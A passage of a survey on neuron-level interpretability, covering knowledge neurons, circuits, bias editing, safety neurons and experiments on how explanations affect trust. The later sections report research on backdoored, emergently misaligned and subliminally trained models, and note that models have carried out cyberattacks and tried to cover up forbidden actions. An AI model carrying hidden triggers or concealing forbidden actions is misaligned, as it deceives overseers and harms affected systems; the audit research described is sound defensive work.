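Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has α times that activation. The method resembles integrated gradients, but it changes only one neuron and holds the rest fixed. The integral therefore equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero. As Dai and colleagues write it, the method is equivalent to single-neuron ablation, so it would give both A and B in the earlier example a score of zero.

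For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts. They adjusted the cutoff until the average lay between two and five neurons per fact, so the resulting average of about four is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons. Changing these neurons gave better evidence. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only because they were very active had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by rewriting the neurons' output vectors. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they rewrote the vectors of random neurons.

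A fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may still be the highest of any word. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examine this difference between shifting a probability and changing an answer. With the same search, they found a BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But in the four sets of sentences for which they give figures, switching off the neurons they found changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is not a plural word ("scattered rioting" is correct English) but often stands before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together more than the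 rule of grammar.

Niu and colleagues found similar limits with a stronger editing method, ROME, which changes MLP weights. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a sentence began with "Rome", the model's output still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, its completions recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

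The probabilities moved in the expected direction, so these results show that a neuron can influence an answer without determining it. This fits the later finding that facts are spread over many readable neurons. If a report names four neurons as the place where a model stores a fact about a person, the model may well still be able to state that fact even after someone deletes them.

### Small circuits in language models

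Researchers now look for circuits large enough to account for a whole behaviour, and they test the neurons in each circuit as a group. Arora and colleagues searched for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, and one of their tests was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" above "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should do the reverse. Their measure, m, is the model's score for the right form of the verb minus its score for the wrong one.

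To find the neurons, they applied an attribution method called RelP to 300 such pairs for each type of sentence. RelP freezes most of the network's nonlinear steps at the values they had on a given sentence, including the attention weights between words. The remaining computation is almost linear, with a correction where the network multiplies two signals together. One backward pass then gives a slope for every neuron, whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten. A neuron's score is its slope times the difference between its activations on the two sentences. The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit.

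These scores are estimates, so Arora and colleagues checked the circuit by ablation in the original network, using 40 new pairs. They held neurons at their average activation and calculated two quantities:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

In the first test, only the circuit's neurons work normally, and in the second, only the other neurons do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can produce the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons cannot. The second test detects backup neurons. In the invented network, the circuit {A, C} has a faithfulness of 40/40, but B alone scores 30, so the completeness is 0.75 and the researcher knows that the circuit is incomplete.

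About 100 neurons were enough to control which form of the verb the model preferred, and about 200 brought both quantities close to perfect. A neuron is counted separately at each position in the sentence. These neurons are a tiny share of the network, and passing both tests is much stronger evidence than a list of neurons with high attribution scores.

The second task required two steps of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The search found 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by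 a chosen factor, a form of steering. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 questions of this kind, steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons by their estimated effect will turn up some with large effects, whether or not those neurons mean anything. The more convincing evidence is that the answers changed as one would expect from the groups' names. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas, suppressing the "Texas" group should not have made it answer with the capitals of other states.

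Researchers who choose neurons by hand may pick the ones that fit the explanation they hope for. A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removes much of this risk. For each neuron, it lists the words in the prompt that drive it and the possible answers it makes more or less likely. A program groups neurons with similar lists, and language models write the descriptions. On groups that people had already chosen, the automatic descriptions predicted what drives the neurons about as well as an expert's did, and predicted their effects on the answer better (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65).

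The program sorted the neurons for the capitals task into 64 groups. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, and switching off another group made "Texas" the top answer. Most groups had little effect when Arora and colleagues switched them off alone. Some of these may be unimportant and others may have backups, and switching off one neuron or one group at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

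### What the circuits leave unexplained

The account of Dallas, Texas and Austin uses only 23 of the 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. Of the six groups, "state" failed its test because steering it did not change the model's top answer, even though the idea of a state seems essential to the question. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every task. Because these neurons are always active, they reveal little about any one task, but the model may still depend on them.

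The connections are harder to interpret than the neurons. For subject-verb agreement, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. RelP freezes the attention pattern, so it can trace what information a word passes on but not why the model attended to that word.

Labels can also be misleading for neurons that matter. One of the highest-scoring neurons for verb agreement has the automatic description "words indicating qualities or categories". When the researchers read its strongest examples, they found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "plural" could have missed it. One reason for such failures may be that researchers usually label a neuron by the words it fires on. In *ADAG*, the eight preceding word fragments were enough to explain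 a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause increasingly lay further back in the text.

Both tasks also have a known right answer, and the verb task has an obvious sentence to compare with. A refused loan application has no known right answer and no obvious comparison. An auditor could compare it with the same application at a higher income, from a different postcode or under another name. Each comparison can attribute the refusal only to neurons whose activations differ between the two versions, so each could produce a different circuit for the same refusal.

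## Using neurons to find and correct bias and harmful behaviour

An auditor can test a loan model for sex discrimination without looking inside it, by submitting the same application once under a man's name and once under a woman's. This test covers only the details that the auditor thinks of varying, and a difference in the answers doesn't show what to change in the model. Examining neurons could help with both problems. The auditor would have to show that the model represents the applicant's sex and that the decision depends on that representation, then change the representation and check how the model treats applicants afterwards.

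Finding a neuron that represents sex and switching it off may not reveal or correct bias in a language model's loan decisions. The model has to represent sex to choose between "he" and "she", so the neuron is little evidence that sex affects the decisions. Switching it off may have no effect if another neuron carries the same information. If the auditor does remove the information, the model may get worse at tasks that need it, or may still react to proxies (details that correlate with sex, such as a career break).

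The final check can also miss people who are still affected. Suppose a hiring model has a neuron that responds to female names and takes 0.5 points off every woman's score. A second neuron takes another 1.0 point off the scores of the 20% of women who went to a women's college. The average penalty is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.7 points. Deleting the name neuron cuts the average to 0.2, which looks like a success, but women from those colleges still lose 1.0 point, down from 1.5.

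### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics to trace bias through a network. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects their illness. Part of the drug's effect is direct, and part passes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Working mostly with GPT-2, Vig and colleagues treated each neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's output, as a mediator between the prompt and the next word.

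For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured bias as

y = P(he) / P(she)

The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 ≈ 93

To find how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has on the man prompt. The relative change in y is the neuron's indirect effect. If y doubled from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, they used the man prompt but kept the neuron at its activation on the nurse prompt. Causal evidence is much easier to get for networks than for people, because a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, while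 a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Vig and colleagues found that much of the gender effect passed through relatively few components. Some components amplified one another, while others worked fairly independently. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the network isn't linear. Each effect is a proportional change in y, so if one route doubled y and the other tripled it, the separate effects would be 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but together the routes would multiply y by 6, a total effect of 5. The same patterns appeared in two other models that predict the next word and, less clearly, in three models that fill gaps in sentences.

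The total effect measures correct pronoun use as well as bias, because a model that follows "The man said that" with "he" is using the word correctly. If GPT-2 had treated "he" and "she" equally after "nurse", the total effect would still have been about 12. If a larger model had twice the y(man) and the same y(nurse), its total effect would be roughly twice as large. Vig and colleagues report that larger models have larger gender bias effects, but some of that increase could come from better grammar. A neuron with a high indirect effect may also be needed for ordinary pronouns, so an engineer who edits it should check that y(nurse) moves towards 1 and that y(man) stays high.

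### Searching neuron descriptions for faces and text

Instead of starting from a known bias, an auditor can describe all the neurons and search the descriptions for anything that shouldn't be there. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did this for image networks with a procedure called MILAN. For each neuron, MILAN takes the set E of image regions where the neuron is active and searches for the description d that maximises

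log P(d | E) − log P(d)

A description scores well if it suits these regions and would be unusual for other images. Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.002. The ratios are 4 and 50, so MILAN selects "dog faces", even though "an animal" is more probable for these regions.

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to find neurons sensitive to faces in networks trained on datasets whose makers had obscured people's faces. This matters for privacy because it suggests that obscuring the faces didn't stop the networks from learning about them. It doesn't show that the networks can recognise anybody, or that these neurons influence their output.

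In another application, an image classifier had learned to rely on text in images of particular classes. Hernandez and colleagues made it more robust by deleting the neurons that were sensitive to text. The X-ray model that responds to hospital markings has a very similar problem. The result is encouraging because MILAN's descriptions aren't limited to a list of concepts. A radiologist who found "text in the corner" among the descriptions of a pneumonia model's neurons would have reason to worry even if nobody had suspected the markings. Finding no such description would be much weaker evidence that the model is sound than finding one would be that it is flawed.

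### From word choices to job applications

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for neurons behind social bias and suppressed them. They gave BERT and RoBERTa, another early language model, sentences that express a positive or negative view of an unnamed group, and compared the probabilities of two groups, d₁ and d₂, as the missing word. They attributed the gap

|P(d₁) − P(d₂)|

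to individual neurons with a variant of integrated gradients, then set the neurons with the largest shares to zero. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences to anti-stereotypical ones, the edited models were fairer and still predicted text well. The method is cheap because it needs no retraining. But preferences between short sentences are a long way from decisions about people.

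In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, decide whom to interview from job applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race and sex. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for different groups differed by up to 12 percentage points. Where the models were biased, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race and sex from cues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not show the bias.

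Karvonen and Marks corrected the open models by editing directions in their activations, not single neurons. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1 that tracks sex, the edit is

h′ = h + (m − h·d) d

Here h·d measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and m is a neutral value. If men's applications averaged 3 and women's −1, m could be 1. The edit gives every applicant the value m, whatever the application suggests about their sex. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, and the models largely kept their general abilities.

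Redundancy is less of a problem for this method than for deleting neurons one at a time, because the edit cancels the combined signal of all the neurons that write along d, and nobody has to find them. The edit could still miss information about sex that lies along other directions, so the measured interview rates matter more than the edit itself. The interview test is a much more realistic test of fairness than the pronoun and stereotype experiments, and it didn't require anyone to explain a neuron.

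### Neurons that make a model refuse

Another line of work looks for neurons that lead language models to refuse harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared activations in versions of a model with and without safety training, and identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons". Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other version as it generated text restored over 90% of the safety performance. This is good causal evidence, but 5% is still a lot of neurons, about 23,000 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

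Other searches have produced different sets. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* describes safety neurons that make up less than 1% of a model's parameters, lie mostly in the attention layers and differ from one language to another. *SafeNexus* (2026) looks for safety neurons that a model uses for text, images and audio alike, and then strengthens them. These studies define neurons differently and apply different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable. Because safety neurons can differ between languages, an engineer who repairs a model's English safety neurons should test the model in other languages before concluding that it is safe.

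What a safety neuron contributes is also easy to misread. An MLP neuron works on one position in the text at a time and can't compare words, so, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out, it can't directly detect which word of a prompt is harmful. It can only strengthen or transform a signal that is already in the residual stream. The researchers therefore choose neurons by what they write. For each neuron they calculate

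cᵢ = āᵢ (vᵢ · r)

where āᵢ is the neuron's average activation over the response, vᵢ is its output vector, and r is the refusal direction, along which the residual stream moves when the model declines a request. A neuron with a large positive cᵢ pushes towards refusal. Strengthening it should make the model refuse more often, but there is no reason to expect the model to get better at recognising harm.

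Redundancy affects safety neurons too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images, notes that when researchers silence one safety neuron, parallel neurons compensate. A single round of searching therefore misses some safety neurons.

Side effects are harder to avoid because the neurons that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found that activating the shared neurons in the pattern produced by helpfulness training made the model less safe, while activating them in the pattern produced by safety training made it less helpful. The two aims require different activations from the same neurons, so an engineer who adjusts them is trading one aim against the other and has to measure both.

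### Detecting, steering and auditing with untrained neurons

The same researchers used safety neurons to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its response will be harmful. Detectors usually learn from labelled examples, but Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons can serve as detectors without them. In their experiments on open-weight models, either an AI agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for each task, based on the passages that activate a neuron most, its automatically generated description and a readout of what its output vector contributes.

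These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with thousands of examples of a known kind of abuse should therefore train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

For steering, Shone and Dunlap used a neuron's output vector v directly. They added it to the residual stream regardless of context:

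h′ = h + s v

Here h is the residual stream and s sets the steering strength. The output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Compared with trained methods, neurons did better at steering than at detection. One plausible reason is that a neuron's output vector is fixed, so steering with it doesn't require knowing every context in which the neuron fires. A detector, however, fails whenever the neuron fires on the wrong text or doesn't fire on the right text.

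Shone and Dunlap's audits compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. Every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, so an auditor can see which neurons changed. Researchers had deliberately given each model one of three faults. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The rest had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

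The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the model's weights. These methods are valuable for finding backdoors because nobody can test every possible trigger. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, which helps explain why a neuron's old description can still be informative. In a separate case study, most of the methods they tested for "unlearning" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

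An auditor needs the weights of both models to make this comparison, and outsiders rarely have them for commercial systems. The comparison also suits faults that came from fine-tuning. GPT-2 learned to associate nurses with women during its original training, so there is no earlier, unbiased GPT-2 to compare it with.

Finding a backdoor may also be easier than disabling it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but finding it requires already knowing the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering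 does to written answers. A model may still choose the right option when it can no longer write a usable paragraph, so a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a correction had no side effects.

Auditors now have strong alternatives to neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it, which can help auditors check whether a model has inferred a protected attribute. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. However, the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction,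 not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

Demand for this kind of investigation is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into understandable parts, in order to eventually understand them fully. The team now gives more attention to catching misbehaviour and finding its causes. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what in the context led to those decisions.

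### An audit of moral reasoning

Dasdan and colleagues used neuron descriptions to study how a model handles moral questions, in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*. Their 54 prompts were 17 dilemmas and questions about policy or ethics, 6 role-plays and 31 trolley problems. In 15 of the trolley problems, they varied how someone could divert the tram, for example with a lever, a bribe or a military order. In the other 16, they varied who would die, such as five children or one elderly person.

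For each prompt, they recorded the neurons whose activation was extreme for that neuron, typically 21,000 to 50,000 of them, along with Transluce's descriptions. They gave a neuron an ethics label if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm", "safety" or "rights". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used a listed word in an unrelated sense, such as "justice" in "criminal justice system".

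In every group of prompts, about 5% of the recorded neurons had an ethics label. When Dasdan and colleagues ranked the neurons by activation relative to each neuron's usual extremes, the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron had a median rank of 3 in the trolley problems and 9 in the other prompts. The model recommended intervening in 19 trolley problems, advised against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

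According to Dasdan and colleagues, the 5% does not show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, and the high ranking does not show that ethics drives them. A model that reasons well about a medical dilemma needs to represent medicine, law and numbers, and the neurons that do so may have no ethical word in their descriptions. A strongly active neuron may also have no influence on the verdict, and the researchers did not change any neurons to test for influence.

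The study's design also limits its conclusions in other ways. It included no comparable prompts without moral content, so there is no baseline for judging whether 5% is high or low. The model answered each prompt only once, so the effect of the wording cannot be separated from chance. The recorded activations covered both the prompt and the answer, so an ethics neuron may have fired because the model had just written the word "ethical". Dasdan and colleagues did not check whether the neuron descriptions were accurate on these prompts, and relabelling a single neuron would change their ranking results.

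The audit is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Many of the most prominent descriptions matched the setting of a dilemma, such as railways or religion, and the phrase "five people tied up" coincided with a group of neurons for medical restraint and bondage. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine how the model frames its reasoning. They call it a "vocabulary trap" when irrelevant wording changes the verdict in this way. Researchers would test for one by comparing repeated answers to prompts with the same moral content but different wording, then intervening on the suspected neurons.

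They also conjecture that describing concrete harm to identifiable people moves ethics-labelled neurons up the ranking more than moral vocabulary does. A request to rank five moral foundations was full of moral terms, but its highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron came 78th. However, an abstract question about America's role in the world had one in second place, which counts against the conjecture.

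### Whether acting on a fact is right

Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard they call mechanistic alignment. A model meets it if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions, even when the wording varies. The standard is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that the conclusions are good, since a model that detected suffering and reliably recommended more of it would also meet the standard.

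A morally relevant fact, such as an applicant's sex, raises three separate questions: whether the model represents it, whether the model acts on it, and whether acting on it is right. Well-tested neuron descriptions give evidence on the first question, and ablation, steering and matched applications give evidence on the second. None of these methods can answer the third, because the same mechanism can be acceptable in one use and wrong in another. For example, a neuron for sex could have the same label and the same effect on the score in a model that estimates the risk of heart disease and in one that selects job applicants, but normally only the first model should consider sex.

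People can also agree on every fact about a mechanism and disagree about what to correct. Vig and colleagues consider a model unbiased if it gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse". Someone who wants a model to reflect the actual workforce would choose a different target. Karvonen and Marks count any gap in how a model treats equally qualified applicants as bias, including gaps in favour of women and Black candidates. A person who supports some preference for disadvantaged groups might want a different correction, and examining the activations can't resolve that disagreement.

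Definitions of fairness can be incompatible. Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 80% of group A but only 50% of group B would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Applicants who would repay but are refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
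| Applicants who would default but are approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

An approval is equally reliable in both groups, and good payers run the same risk of refusal. But the approval rates differ, and people who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. In general,

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R × T

where p is the share of a group who would repay, R is the share of approved applicants who repay, T is the share of good payers who get approval, and F is the share of defaulters who get it. If p differs between groups and R and T are the same, F must differ, unless every approved applicant repays or the lender approves nobody who would repay. Alexandra Chouldechova derived a relation of this form in 2017 for predictions of reoffending.

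If the lender's auditor found the neurons that represent group membership, an engineer could use them to change these figures, but every change has a drawback. For example, approving 800 people in each group would mean lending to at least 300 people in group B who would default. The lender might need a separate rule for each group to give defaulters in both the same chance of approval without refusing more good payers in either. An auditor who regards any use of group membership as a fault would then count the correction as bias.

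## How explanations affect people's trust

The people who study a model's neurons are seldom the ones who act on its advice. A doctor or a loan officer, for example, must decide in each case whether to follow the model. The claim that explaining neurons will make models trustworthy is partly a prediction about these decisions, and experiments with people can test that prediction.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

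In addition to Lipton's distinctions between senses of trust, experiments need to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a model's advice. An employee may have to use a system they distrust, and someone who says they trust a system may override it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

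*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust in a way that connects it to the model's actual abilities. A person trusts a model to keep a "contract" if they believe it can do so and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person expects of the model, such as accurate diagnoses or equal treatment of different races. Trusting a model to keep one contract does not imply trusting it to keep another, and trust applies only when a mistake could harm the person.

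On this definition, trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and doctors trust the model because of the interface. Their trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate, because they would trust an inaccurate model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and Miller propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring their trust again. A larger drop means that more of the original trust was warranted.

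An explanation can give people warranted trust in a model without making the model more accurate. Suppose a yes-or-no model is right for 90% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Someone who learns this pattern can follow the model's advice for younger patients, do the opposite for older ones, and be right 90% of the time.

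### When an explanation improves decisions

Higher acceptance of a model's advice is poor evidence that an explanation works. Suppose a model gives doctors yes-or-no advice on 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. Without an explanation, the doctors accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, those rates rise to 95% and 90%. The doctors then accept 80 more pieces of right advice and 80 more pieces of wrong advice, so they make no more correct decisions than before.

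| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 680 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| All advice accepted | 780 (78%) | 940 (94%) |
| Correct final decisions | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |

When a model gives yes-or-no advice, a doctor decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The explanation leads doctors to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected for 160 patients, and that advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for the other 80. The doctors' decisions are therefore no better overall, even though a survey would probably find that they trust the model more.

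In general, if p is the share of advice that is right, and people accept a share A of the right advice and W of the wrong advice, then

accuracy = pA + (1 − p)(1 − W)

The formula shows a risk that the table does not. If the model is used at another hospital where only 60% of its advice is right, and the doctors' habits stay the same, their accuracy falls to 71% without the explanation and to 61% with it. The explanation has made the doctors more dependent on the quality of the model's advice and less able to notice when it gets worse.

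Accepting more of the model's advice, right or wrong, can improve accuracy if people had been rejecting too much good advice. But in this example, doctors told to follow the model every time would reach 80% accuracy without any explanation. To do better than the model alone, they have to reject more wrong advice than right advice. An explanation is therefore most valuable if it makes people rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

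A doctor who agrees with a model may have reached the same diagnosis alone, so agreement alone doesn't show that the doctor relied on the model. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore made a decision before they saw the advice and could revise it afterwards. Researchers can then count how often participants correct a wrong decision after right advice, and how often they keep a right decision despite wrong advice.

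### Apartment prices and a transparent model

Even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail to help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight of an apartment's features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw the model as a black box. All groups saw the same apartments and, with one deliberate exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

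In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. All the groups would have made better estimates for ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

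The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box, although the weights on their screens showed its cause. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country.

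The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared when a note marked an apartment as unusual.

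The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay, and by Jacovi and Miller's standard the experiments measured reliance more than trust. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. The explanation was also completely faithful, since the weights it showed were the whole model. Better neuron labels would not remove this problem, and a list of 20 labelled neurons gives a reader more to take in than eight weights.

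### Doctors and chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on people much closer to the intended users. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images. For each image, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the prediction, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. To motivate participants, the researchers doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth.

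Across all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. When the model was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when its answer came with text, and an average of 63.8% of the time otherwise. As in the invented example, though to a lesser degree, text made people accept more advice, including bad advice.

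Participants nevertheless rated the text explanations highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the same classifier made both sets of predictions. Trust that depends on an explanation's format in this way is unwarranted.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Good explanations of wrong advice were particularly harmful, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than those who saw no explanation. The text could sound right because the model wrote it to fit the finding it had already predicted. But combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when right advice came with a sound explanation and wrong advice came with a visibly poor one that revealed the error.

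That benefit is real but hard to use, because a doctor does not know beforehand whether an explanation matches the advice. The result also suggests how a true neuron label could mislead a doctor. For example, a model may diagnose pneumonia when the cloudy area in a lung image is fluid from heart failure. A neuron labelled "lung opacity" may correctly respond to that area. A doctor who checked the label against the image would find it correct and might then accept the wrong diagnosis.

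### Recent evidence on what helps

Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments, mostly from 2023 to 2025, whose results were mixed. They list explanations by example, explanations by important features and displays of the model's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They also note that explanations have often increased over-reliance. The methods they list as helpful include getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept the advice. That fits the apartment experiments, where people who saw the weights did better if they had made their own estimates first.

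The review sorts findings into categories rather than combining them into an average effect, so it cannot show how large the effects are. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices as participants and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that such results may not carry over to experts who make decisions in their own field. The study by Kayser and colleagues is therefore a better guide to what doctors would do, although it was also done online, without real patients.

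### Predicting what excites a neuron

Experiments on neurons have mostly tested whether people can predict a neuron's response, which is an easier question to answer than whether explanations affect trust. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1, treating a whole filter as one unit. They showed people images that excite a unit strongly or weakly and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. The ten participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were artificial images (feature visualisations), compared with 50% for guessing.

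A second experiment with 23 people confirmed that photographs work better. People with experience of such networks did no better than those without. But the researchers made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test, of whether people can tell what in a photograph excites a unit. Online workers saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy that would still excite the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time when they were also shown artificial images that excite the unit, and about as often when shown photographs that do. Without any examples they were right 60% of the time, only about seven percentage points less, perhaps because they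 could guess that covering the main object matters most.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the task with two photographs to more than 1,900 people to test 767 units in nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), although some were newer, much larger, or had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time.

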